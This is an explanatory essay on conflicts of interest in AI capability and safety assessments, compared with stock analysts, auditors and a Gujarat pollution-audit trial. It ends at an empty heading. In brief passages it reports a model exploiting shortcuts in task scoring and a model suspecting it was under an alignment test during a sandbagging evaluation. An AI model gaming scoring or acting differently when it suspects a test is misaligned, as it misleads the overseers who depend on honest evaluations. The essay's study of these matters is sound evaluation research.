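# Conflicts of interest in AI capability and safety assessments: developers' own tests, outside evaluators, and lessons from analysts and fiscal forecasters

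## What counts as a conflict of interest in an AI assessment?

An assessor has a conflict of interest, roughly speaking, when it has a reason to prefer one finding to another. AI developers produce most of the assessments of what their models can do and how much harm they might cause. Outside organisations produce the rest, but they often need something from the developers, such as access to an unreleased model, a fee or permission to publish, and each of these needs gives them such a reason. Customers read the assessments when they choose a product, and regulators and investors read them too, but few of these readers could repeat the tests.

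### Who assesses what

A capability assessment is a judgement of what a model can do, such as write software, break into a computer network or guide a novice through growing a pathogen. A safety assessment is a judgement of whether the model is acceptably unlikely to cause serious harm, given the filters, monitoring and training its developer has put in place. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, described in 2025 how its members run the two in sequence. A developer first tests whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. If it has, the developer adds safeguards and tests whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. If it hasn't, the developer can skip most of that second stage, so the capability result matters a great deal. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party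 evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for one particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement, which can also draw on documents and interviews.

Developers do most of this work themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of the evaluations cited in developers' publications are internal. A third-party assessment comes from an outside evaluator, an organisation that neither built nor sells the model. Examples include METR, a non-profit; Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and also offers its own product; and HELM, an academic project at Stanford. Governments also run institutes, and two of these, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. The network for such government work, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists ten members in its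 *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), including Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. A few outside evaluators are now starting to work inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access to internal systems or people.

Developers publish assessment results in system cards, which accompany a model and report its tests and safeguards, and in risk reports, which argue that the risk from their models is at a stated level. Evaluators post findings on their own websites, and scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) appear on public leaderboards. System cards do not always make clear who did what. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some cards mention outside evaluators only in the abstract and leave others unnamed. Several of these co-authors work for evaluators, so they also have a stake in the matter.

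### The definition

A careful definition comes from medicine, where doctors and researchers have long had ties to drug companies. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* describes a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. For an AI assessor, the primary interest is finding the right answer and reporting it. The secondary interests are money, career, access and loyalty, most of which are respectable in themselves.

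A conflict of interest is a risk, so it exists whether or not anyone gives way to it. Saying that an assessor has one describes their situation without accusing them of anything. People with conflicts often ask others to judge their decisions and leave their finances alone, which is inadequate because most people who rely on a decision can't judge it, as the National Academies' chapter points out, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. This problem seems even worse for AI, where confidentiality agreements cover much of the evidence.

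Rules tend to focus on money because it is easy to count, not because it corrupts more than anything else, so they can miss other conflicts. Elizabeth Barnes of METR has written that the organisation had accepted no payment from frontier AI labs for running evaluations, but METR still needs the labs' consent to see what the public can't. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) says more generally that the company controls the terms whether it invites an evaluator or pays one. Bak-Coleman, who criticises the evaluators' own independence standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), lists further ties that he thinks the standard handles badly: recent employment, past consulting, pending job offers, family and friends, and the hope of being given access again.

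Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies' chapter bases severity on how valuable the secondary interest is, how long and close the relationship has been, how much discretion the assessor has, how much harm could follow, and who holds the assessor to account. A developer judging its own flagship model has a serious conflict by nearly all of these criteria. A university group that runs a fixed script on a model anyone can buy has far less room to bias the result, even if one of its members used to work for the developer.

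### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have debated independence for longer than anyone in AI, and their rules distinguish two senses of the word. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, which took effect in 2001, treats independence in fact as a state of mind in which the auditor is objective and unbiased. Since nobody can observe a state of mind, the rule adds a test that outsiders can apply. An auditor fails it if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The SEC wanted audits to be sound and investors to trust them, and an auditor's objectivity alone does not secure that trust.

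The National Academies' chapter warns that a loose standard of appearance lets uninformed people cast doubt on proper conduct. The SEC addresses this by asking how the situation would look to a reasonable and well-informed observer, and AI assessments need the same standard. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. A critic might expect these evaluators to lean towards alarm, but their association with the movement alone doesn't settle whether they could judge fairly. A grant from a donor who owns shares in the developer, or one whose renewal depends on frightening results, would be much better evidence of a conflict.

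### A developer's interest can pull two ways

On ordinary tests of ability, though not necessarily on other assessments, a developer has an incentive to exaggerate what its model can do, because buyers can't inspect a model's abilities directly and use benchmark scores as a proxy. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe the loop that follows, in which adoption brings revenue and investors send capital to the high scorers. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives two examples of where this can lead. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and agreed with the benchmark's maker to keep the partnership secret until the release of OpenAI's o3 model. The other example is the admitted manipulation of benchmark results to make Meta's Llama 4 model look more capable.

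On tests of dangerous abilities, developers usually have the opposite incentive, to get a low score. A model that crosses a threshold for hacking or biological weapons triggers its developer's own safeguard requirements, and safeguards cost money, irritate some users and can delay a release. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest in a firm that decides when its own systems are too risky to release while it competes on speed and market position. They mention internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

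Developers don't always benefit from low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, though. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that alarming findings can help developers, because a model that is good at planning or hacking sounds like a powerful product. So readers can't tell from a test's name which result the developer would prefer. The consequences of the result for the developer are a better guide. A hacking score just below the threshold saves the developer trouble, while a score far above it may do little harm if the developer had already decided to restrict the model.

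### Where bias can enter

An assessment can be biased even if all its numbers are accurate. Bias can enter through the choice of test, elicitation, the choice of results to publish, and interpretation and wording.

The choice of test can favour one model even if nobody intended it to. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models all failed. Suppose two models can each solve half of all possible questions. If the organisers keep only the questions that model A fails, A will score zero, while model B will still score about half if its errors are unrelated to A's. A test of dangerous abilities can also be so hard that every model fails it, including models that could already help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the faults that an outside reviewer should look for.

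**Elicitation** is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that an assessor uses to draw out a model's best performance. Much of it is in the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry. In a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An assessor who wanted a reassuring answer could stop at 10 million tokens and truthfully report the lower score. This point holds for any developer's models, although OpenAI has an interest in making it, since it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline of its models through Codex, its own product.

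**Choice of results to publish.** Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results from a larger set. If a developer tries five equally defensible set-ups whose scores differ only by random, normally distributed noise, and publishes the best, it will on average overstate the model's typical score by about 1.2 standard deviations of that noise. With a standard deviation of three points, the overstatement is about three and a half points. Publishing the lowest of five danger scores understates the danger by the same amount. Dave and colleagues build something like this into their simulation of the AI market, where a model's published score can rise but never fall. Developers can also mislead by leaving out context for a result. When Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, a reason to underperform on purpose, the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples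 from that condition, Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment. OpenAI reported both findings. Reporting only the first would have been accurate but much more reassuring. A developer may also hold a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from an outside evaluator's report before publication.

**Interpretation and wording.** METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the model can complete with a given reliability. Its first estimate for the earlier GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the task or its scoring, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The model's runs hadn't changed, so a judgement about what should count as success roughly halved the estimate. Wording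 leaves even more room for judgement. "We found no evidence that the model can help build a weapon" may be based on a strong test or a weak one, and the Frontier Model Forum lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence as a common flaw in safety arguments.

### What a conflict does to a favourable report

Bayes' rule shows how much a favourable report should reassure a reader. The rule combines what the reader believed beforehand with how often the assessor passes models of each kind:

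$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})\,P(\text{unsafe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})\,P(\text{unsafe}) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})\,P(\text{safe})}$$

All the numbers in this example are invented. A reader initially believes there is a 30% chance that a model is unsafe, so out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be unsafe.

| | Strict assessor | Lenient assessor |
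|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe models passed | 10% | 80% |
| Share of safe models passed | 90% | 98% |
| Unsafe models among those passed | 30 of 660 | 240 of 926 |
| Chance that a passed model is unsafe | 4.5% | about 26% |

A pass from the strict assessor lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is unsafe from 30% to 4.5%, while a pass from the lenient assessor barely changes it. The lenient assessor's approval carries little information because it approves nearly everything, even though it hasn't lied about any particular model and most of the models it passes are safe.

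When the strict assessor fails a model, there is a 79% chance that the model is unsafe. When the lenient assessor fails one, the chance is 81%. A conflict of interest that pushes towards approval therefore removes most of the value of favourable reports but leaves unfavourable ones about as credible as before. It also makes unfavourable reports much rarer, since the lenient assessor fails 74 models in 1,000 and the strict one fails 340.

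Readers often don't know whether a strict or a lenient assessor wrote the report. If the two seem equally likely beforehand, a pass leaves a 17% chance that the model is unsafe, so a strict assessor's pass reassures readers much less than it would if they knew the assessor was strict. This is a good argument for disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network of government institutes, asks evaluators to state their relationship with the developer so that readers can judge whether they need further independent tests.

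### Why look at analysts, auditors and fiscal forecasters

Applying the formula to a real assessor requires its two pass rates, but AI assessments don't have a long record from which to estimate them. Developers change their models every few months. Safeguards may prevent the harm that an assessment warned of, and an unsafe model may never reach anyone who would misuse it.

Other professions have had their judgements checked against outcomes for decades. A stock analyst forecasts a company's earnings, and the company soon reports the real figure. Some are affiliated analysts, whose employers also sell services, such as underwriting, to the company they rate. Auditors mostly work under an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the assessed party chooses and pays its assessor, and some of the accounts they approve later turn out to be wrong. Independent fiscal institutions, such as Britain's Office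 for Budget Responsibility and the US Congressional Budget Office, are public bodies, separate from the finance ministry, that forecast or check public finances. Their forecasts can later be compared with the actual deficit. None of these outcomes is a perfect stand-in for the safety of an AI model, but they let researchers measure error instead of guessing at motives. With analysts, researchers can also compare two people who forecast the same company's earnings for the same quarter, when only one of them has an employer that wants the company's business.

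## How biased are stock analysts whose banks do business with the company?

The size of the bias depends a lot on what the analyst is predicting. In the best-controlled comparison, analysts whose banks were selling a company's shares forecast its earnings about the same way other analysts did, but were clearly more inclined to recommend buying the stock. The cost to investors who followed their advice is less certain, with estimates ranging from nothing to about 18 percentage points in a year.

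### How banks came to pay for favourable research

An investment bank earns underwriting fees from companies for selling their new shares to investors. Its brokerage arm earns commissions when investors trade. Analysts used to work mainly for the brokerage, where their reports brought in trades. According to press accounts quoted in *The Relation Between Analysts' Forecasts of Long-Term Earnings Growth and Stock Price* (Dechow, Hutton and Sloan, 2000), trading no longer paid for research after commissions fell, and the corporate finance departments began covering part of the cost.

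Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, explain that banks once assigned an analyst to a company only after its shares were on the market. By the 1990s, analysts were helping banks vet companies and win their business. In surveys of firms that had gone public, about three-quarters of executives said that the research department and its analyst's reputation were key factors in choosing a lead underwriter.

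An analyst's pay depended on reputation and revenue. Banks judged reputation largely by an annual *Institutional Investor* poll of more than 750 money managers and institutions. Of the ways analysts brought in revenue, underwriting was the easiest to measure, and those who helped bring in deals could earn bonuses two to four times those of analysts who didn't. A Morgan Stanley memo that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 1992 gave the bank's policy as "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients". Companies applied pressure too. In 1999 a Salomon Smith Barney analyst downgraded the insurer Conseco, and people close to the bank told the *Journal* that Conseco's chief executive had threatened to withhold business unless the analyst recanted. Salomon had helped manage more than $7 billion of Conseco's securities the year before, and Conseco confirmed that the bank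 would have no part in its next offering.

Anecdotes like these can't show how common such pressure was. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, looked for evidence of it by comparing the forecasts and careers of 12,336 analysts at 619 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. They had no data on pay, so they tracked moves between the ten or so most prestigious houses and the rest. Among experienced analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic tenth were 90% more likely than others to move up to a prestigious house and 38% less likely to move down from one. Only two or three in a hundred analysts moved up each year, so the 90% amounts to about two and a half extra moves per hundred.

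Accuracy also helped analysts' careers. The most accurate tenth were 52% more likely to move up, and the least accurate were 62% more likely to move down. Hong and Kubik also report that accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more when analysts covered stocks that their brokerage house had underwritten. That would be the most direct evidence of a conflict, but it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, so I put more weight on the general result.

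### Two analysts, one company

In *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, Lin and McNichols (1998) drew on 2,400 share offerings by listed US companies between 1989 and 1994. They took the last forecast or recommendation that the lead underwriter's analyst issued before an offering and paired it with one on the same company from an analyst whose bank had not underwritten its shares. Paired earnings forecasts had to be issued within sixty days of each other, as did paired recommendations. The pairing matters because banks don't cover companies at random, and an analyst who follows fast-growing firms will look optimistic next to one who follows utilities.

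| Before the offering | Lead underwriter's analyst | Unaffiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Forecast of yearly earnings growth over five years | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Average recommendation (1 = strong buy, 5 = strong sell) | 1.74 | 2.10 |
| Share of recommendations that were "sell" or "strong sell" | 0.7% | 5.8% |

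The two earnings forecasts are practically the same. The growth forecasts differ by about half a point, and the recommendations by about a third of a grade. Lin and McNichols suggest that this may be because some predictions are easier to check than others. Earnings come out within the year, but a growth forecast takes five years to fail, and a recommendation often comes with no date or target return at all. (They also offer an innocent reading, that companies pick banks which like their long-term prospects.)

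If AI assessors behave the same way, we should expect less bias in a benchmark score that outsiders can reproduce than in a verdict that a model is safe enough to release. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason to look for bias in safety verdicts first.

Dechow and colleagues found a much larger gap in growth forecasts. They compared 7,169 forecasts, 622 of them from affiliated analysts, with what the companies behind 1,179 offerings went on to earn between 1981 and the mid-1990s. Unaffiliated analysts overestimated yearly growth by 10.3 percentage points and affiliated analysts by 14.4. Affiliated analysts' growth forecasts were also 6.5 points higher for each extra percentage point of the offering's value that the lead bank earned in fees.

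I doubt affiliation explains all four points. Dechow and colleagues didn't match their analysts by company, and they mention that affiliated and unaffiliated forecasts differed relatively little on offerings that both groups covered. The fee result is also weaker than it sounds, since fees explained less than 1% of the variation in forecast errors, and small, fast-growing companies may pay higher percentage fees. The half-point from the matched pairs seems a better estimate of the effect of affiliation itself.

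The 10.3 is probably the more striking number, because it means that analysts with no underwriting tie were still far too optimistic, and by more than any estimate of the extra bias from affiliation. Some of them may have been hoping to win the next deal. Ke and Yu (2006) suggest another motive. They found evidence consistent with analysts biasing earnings forecasts to please managers who could give them private information, whether or not the analyst's firm had an investment bank. Unaffiliated analysts are therefore a poor unbiased benchmark, and comparing them with affiliated analysts misses any bias the two groups share.

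### What the advice was worth

Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that first sold shares to the public in 1990 and 1991, since investors know least about companies at that stage. Within a year of the offerings, analysts made 214 "buy" recommendations, 112 of them from the lead underwriter. A year later, the underwriters' picks had trailed companies of similar size by 5.3% and the other analysts' picks had beaten them by 13.1%, a gap of 18.4 percentage points. Adjusting for size, timing and industry reduced the gap to 15.5 points.

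This effect is large, but the sample is small and noisy. The reported t-statistic implies a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 34 points, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain, but its size is not. Still, 12 of the 14 banks that recommended both their own offerings and other banks' did worse on their own. If affiliation made no difference and the banks' results were independent, 12 or more would do worse on their own less than 1% of the time.

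Lin and McNichols found no such gap for companies that were already listed. Investors who followed the underwriter's analyst did about as well as those who followed other analysts. This result contradicts Michaely and Womack's less than it first appears to. Lin and McNichols held the set of companies fixed, so they could not detect the effect of an analyst's choice of which stocks to recommend. They also stopped measuring returns when an analyst changed the rating or dropped the stock, whereas Michaely and Womack measured them for the full year.

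A third comparison is between whole firms. Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007), in *Comparing the stock recommendation performance of investment banks and independent research firms*, covered January 1996 to June 2003 and found that independent firms' buy recommendations beat the banks' by 3.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year. The banks' shortfall was concentrated in the period after the NASDAQ peaked in 2000, according to *Buying stocks?*, a University of Michigan summary of the research. The seven-year average may therefore largely reflect banks that kept recommending technology stocks as prices fell, rather than a steady yearly shortfall.

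The banks were better than the independents at identifying stocks to avoid. Stocks that the banks rated "hold" or "sell" went on to do worse, by 4.5 points a year, than those that the independents rated the same way. This fits the earlier point that lenient assessors' rare unfavourable reports stay credible.

### Did the bank sway the analyst, or did the company choose a fan?

All these gaps have an innocent explanation. Suppose several banks' analysts value a company honestly, each with some error, and the company hires the bank that values it most highly. That bank's analyst will be too optimistic on average, because the highest estimate tends to be one that erred upward. Economists call this selection bias, or the winner's curse, and it has proved hard to separate from deliberate bias.

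Several of the findings above don't show whether underwriters' analysts were swayed by the banking business or sincerely overrated their clients. Twelve of the 14 banks did worse on their own clients' stocks, which shows that underwriters weren't simply worse at picking stocks, but a bank that won a deal because it overvalued the company would also do worse on its own clients. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about client stocks than about the other stocks they covered. That rules out general optimism as the explanation, but not sincere optimism about the companies that hired their bank.

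The timing of the recommendations is more informative. Stocks had fallen by 1.6% on average in the month before their underwriter's analyst recommended buying them, while stocks recommended by other analysts had risen by 4.1%. Michaely and Womack interpret the underwriters' recommendations as a "booster shot" for clients in trouble. They concede that an analyst who had sincerely settled on a value before the offering would also see a bargain when the price dropped.

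Lin and McNichols tracked recommendations from three years before an offering to three years after. The lead underwriter's analyst was already 0.2 of a grade more favourable about three years beforehand, and the gap widened to 0.5 around the offering before shrinking again. The early gap looks like selection, meaning companies chose banks whose analysts already favoured them, but some of these analysts may already have had a client to protect. Banks tend to keep their clients, and in a larger set of offerings the lead underwriter led about 65% of the same company's later ones. The widening could also reflect either selection or analysts protecting a client.

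The better evidence comes from how investors reacted to a "hold". The price fell 2.2 percentage points more over three days when the "hold" came from the underwriter's analyst. For "buy" and "strong buy", there was no reliable difference in the first year after an offering. If companies merely chose the most enthusiastic bank, investors should have discounted all its analyst's ratings. Instead, they seem to have believed that an affiliated analyst says "hold" when he means "sell", which suggests that the bias was strategic, or at least that investors thought so.

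Michaely and Womack also put the question to 31 finance professionals. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose the conflict of interest over the winner's curse, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. This is a tiny opinion poll, and press coverage may have shaped the answers, though the bankers had little reason to blame their own profession.

A better test looks at how analysts behave after the company has chosen its bank. O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005), in *Analyst Impartiality and Investment Banking Relationships*, measured how quickly analysts revised their ratings and found that affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade and faster to upgrade from "hold". Selection can explain why an analyst starts out too optimistic, but it less easily explains why he then responds faster to good news than to bad, unless he is also reluctant to change his mind.

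I think both effects are real and that selection alone can't explain the evidence, particularly the memo, the bonuses and the career results. Nobody has convincingly measured how much each effect contributes. That may not matter to an investor deciding whether to trust a "buy", since the rating is inflated either way. But it should matter to a regulator, because separating analysts from bankers doesn't stop a company from hiring the bank whose analysts already like it most. The same problem arises with credit ratings and audits.

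### Reputation and inside knowledge

Banks also have reasons to keep their analysts honest, because research helps sell shares only if investors believe it. Large investors have some leverage because they vote in the *Institutional Investor* poll and, over a quarter or a year, direct commissions to brokers whose research helps them. According to Lin and McNichols, Hansen and Sarin (1996) found no extra optimism in near-term earnings forecasts around offerings and concluded that reputation keeps analysts in check. The matched pairs support them on near-term earnings, but the bias in recommendations was much larger, so reputation evidently wasn't enough to prevent it there.

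A good reputation can protect an analyst from the consequences of error. In Hong and Kubik's data, poor accuracy made ordinary analysts more likely to move down, but apparently not "All-Americans", the winners of the poll.

An underwriter inspects a company closely before selling its shares, so its analyst may also know more than outsiders do. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that the conflicts benefited capital markets because banks, by offering favourable research in exchange for underwriting business, could credibly signal good inside information that securities law made too costly to state openly. If that were the main effect, underwriters' recommendations should have moved prices more and predicted returns better than unaffiliated ones. For newly listed companies, they did neither. The evidence is more favourable for companies already on the market, where prices rose about 1.4 points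 more on a lead underwriter's "strong buy" than on an unaffiliated one in the second year after an offering. I think some informational advantage is plausible, and it may explain why affiliated advice on already listed companies did no worse than other advice despite being more favourable.

### Do investors correct for the bias?

Investors partly allow for this bias, some much more than others. In initial public offerings, prices rose by 2.7% around a "buy" recommendation from an underwriter's analyst and by 4.4% around one from any other analyst. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' recommendations, though the difference is only marginally significant. The discount was also far too small, given how the stocks performed over the following year.

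Dechow and colleagues tested more formally whether investors had seen through the inflated growth forecasts. If investors had, share prices would already have allowed for the expected shortfall, and would have dropped later only if growth was even worse than that. The researchers used five years of returns to infer the error investors had expected. Affiliated analysts' forecasts were too high by 14.3 points on average (weighting each offering equally), but prices allowed for only about 2.7, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so investors had more or less taken the forecasts at face value. I wouldn't lean on the exact figure, because the sample required companies to survive for five years and long-run stock returns are hard to benchmark.

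Averages like this combine investors who make the mistake with those who don't. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, used the size of trades to tell large investors from small ones. Large traders discounted recommendations, treating a "hold" as a reason to sell, and discounted them further when the analyst had an underwriting tie. Small traders took the ratings literally and didn't adjust for the tie, even though the underwriters' identities were public. Disclosure helped investors who already knew how to use it. It lets readers adjust for a lenient assessor, as argued earlier, but many readers won't make that adjustment.

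### The 2003 settlement

The collapse of technology stocks made this a political issue. In April 2003 ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion in the Global Analyst Research Settlement with the SEC, New York's attorney general and other regulators. Two more banks joined in 2004. Roughly $430 million of the original sum was to buy independent research for the banks' customers over five years, and $80 million was for investor education. The banks had to physically separate research from investment banking, stop bankers from influencing analysts' pay, and keep analysts out of pitches for new business. They also had to publish their analysts' past ratings so customers could check them.

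Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, compared ratings before and after the settlement and the related rules. Affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, but they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. Recommendations also became less informative overall. "Buy" ratings became rarer and more informative, while the other ratings became more common and less informative. It's difficult to attribute all of these changes to the settlement, because many banks moved from five grades to three at about the same time and investors had just lived through a crash.

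The settlement also didn't remove analysts' other motives for bias. Horton, Serafeim and Wu, in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, some of which might later hire them. For these potential employers, the analysts' first forecast of the year was relatively optimistic and their last relatively pessimistic, which would flatter the bank early on and then give it an easy target to beat. The pattern didn't appear for banks unlikely to hire them, and it grew stronger after the settlement. One explanation is that jobs elsewhere became more attractive once banks could no longer reward their analysts for winning deals.

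Several restrictions have since loosened. The independent-research requirement expired in 2009. In 2010 a federal court let the banks drop some terms that overlapped with industry rules, but refused to let bankers and analysts talk more freely without a chaperone. In the JOBS Act of 2012, Congress eased the general rules on analysts' involvement with smaller companies going public. In 2015 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, cut its waiting period for underwriters' research on a newly listed company from 40 days to 10.

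### Bias without a client

Economic forecasters are a useful comparison because they are seldom paid for their political loyalties. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, uses data from 1986 to 2023 from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, which prints each forecaster's name beside the forecast. The team identified the politics of 122 of more than 300 economists from donations, voter registration and work for partisan groups (Lakdawala, 2025).

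When a Republican was president, Republican forecasters predicted economic growth 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic forecasters did. That is a sizeable difference for an economy that often grows by 2% or 3% a year. The Republicans were also less accurate under Republican presidents, which suggests that the error was on their side. The bias appeared in forecasts of growth but not of inflation or unemployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2025).

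These economists worked at banks, consulting firms and universities, and they were forecasting under their own names a figure that the government would soon publish. So forecasts can be biased even when they are easy to check, though the analysts' earnings forecasts might have suggested otherwise. The economists may well have been sincere; they may have believed, for instance, that their party's tax policies would raise growth. And the 122 whose politics could be identified from public information could be more partisan than the rest. Still, a policy that covered only fees and shareholdings would have missed this bias.

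## What changes when the assessed company pays the assessor?

A regulator can change who picks and pays an assessor, though it can't stop economists from having political views. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed who picked and paid the assessors for a random half of several hundred factories, and false pollution reports fell by about 80%. Evidence from credit ratings and drug trials points the same way but is weaker, because nobody assigned the payers at random.

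### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied an audit system that Gujarat's High Court set up in 1996. Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid a private firm to do it. The auditors had to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

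The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could take away a dishonest auditor's certificate. These safeguards don't seem to have been enough. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements. In interviews, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300 at the time.

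The trial covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers and the regulator put about half of them under new rules, which changed four things at once:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor, so no money came from the plant.
- The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
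- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot from the boiler chimney), but the engineers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers'. Honest but careless measurement wouldn't produce so many readings just under the limit, so it looks as though auditors often made the numbers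 up. They even overstated pollution at some very clean plants, perhaps because inventing an unremarkable number was cheaper than measuring.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to about 5%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

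Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. More honest firms joining the scheme cannot easily explain this difference, and neither can the sincere optimism that complicates research on stock analysts. Duflo and colleagues also cite an argument by Bazerman and others that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved with a client. If so, changing who the client was could cure at least most of the problem in Gujarat.

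Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.4). The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. How the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. The regulator seldom threatened closure or cut off the electricity when a plant was slightly over the limit, but did so more than 70% of the time when a reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them.

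Neither system stopped plants from withholding reports. Around 30% filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that, under the old rules, these included especially dirty plants.

### Which of the four changes mattered?

The trial can't fully separate their effects because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. With only 473 plants, the sample was too small to test each part alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the money and still invent the readings. If plants can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business, even with some checking. And an auditor assigned at random for too small a fee can't afford to take the measurements. This reasoning seems sound, but the trial didn't test it.

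Auditors were paid for accuracy only from the second year, when reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others. Duflo and colleagues take this as evidence that the money had an effect of its own. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers introduced the pay by showing auditors how their first-year readings had scored, and some may have responded to proof that someone was checking their readings. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently had a reading re-measured became more accurate at plants under the old rules, which offered no bonus.

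Gujarat later adopted much of the package. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the regulator approved random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the trial economists' own research network, adds that software assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can pick them. The plants pay for the audits at a fixed cost. This may work nearly as well as a central pool, because a plant that can't choose its auditor or negotiate the fee has few ways to reward leniency other than bribery. But the trial tested a version in which the plants paid nothing.

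India's national Environment Audit Rules, which Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors* dates to 29 August 2025, set up a system for certifying private auditors. The rules provide for assigning auditors at random and bar those with financial, family or past consulting ties to a project, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs pooled fees so that companies don't pay their auditors directly.

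The Gujarat results may not apply to other kinds of assessment, as Duflo and colleagues acknowledge. An engineer can check a chimney reading by returning ten days later with the same instruments, but nobody can re-measure a verdict that an AI model is safe enough to release. Where an assessor needs months to learn how a company works, assigning a new one every year would also be wasteful, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments.

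### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

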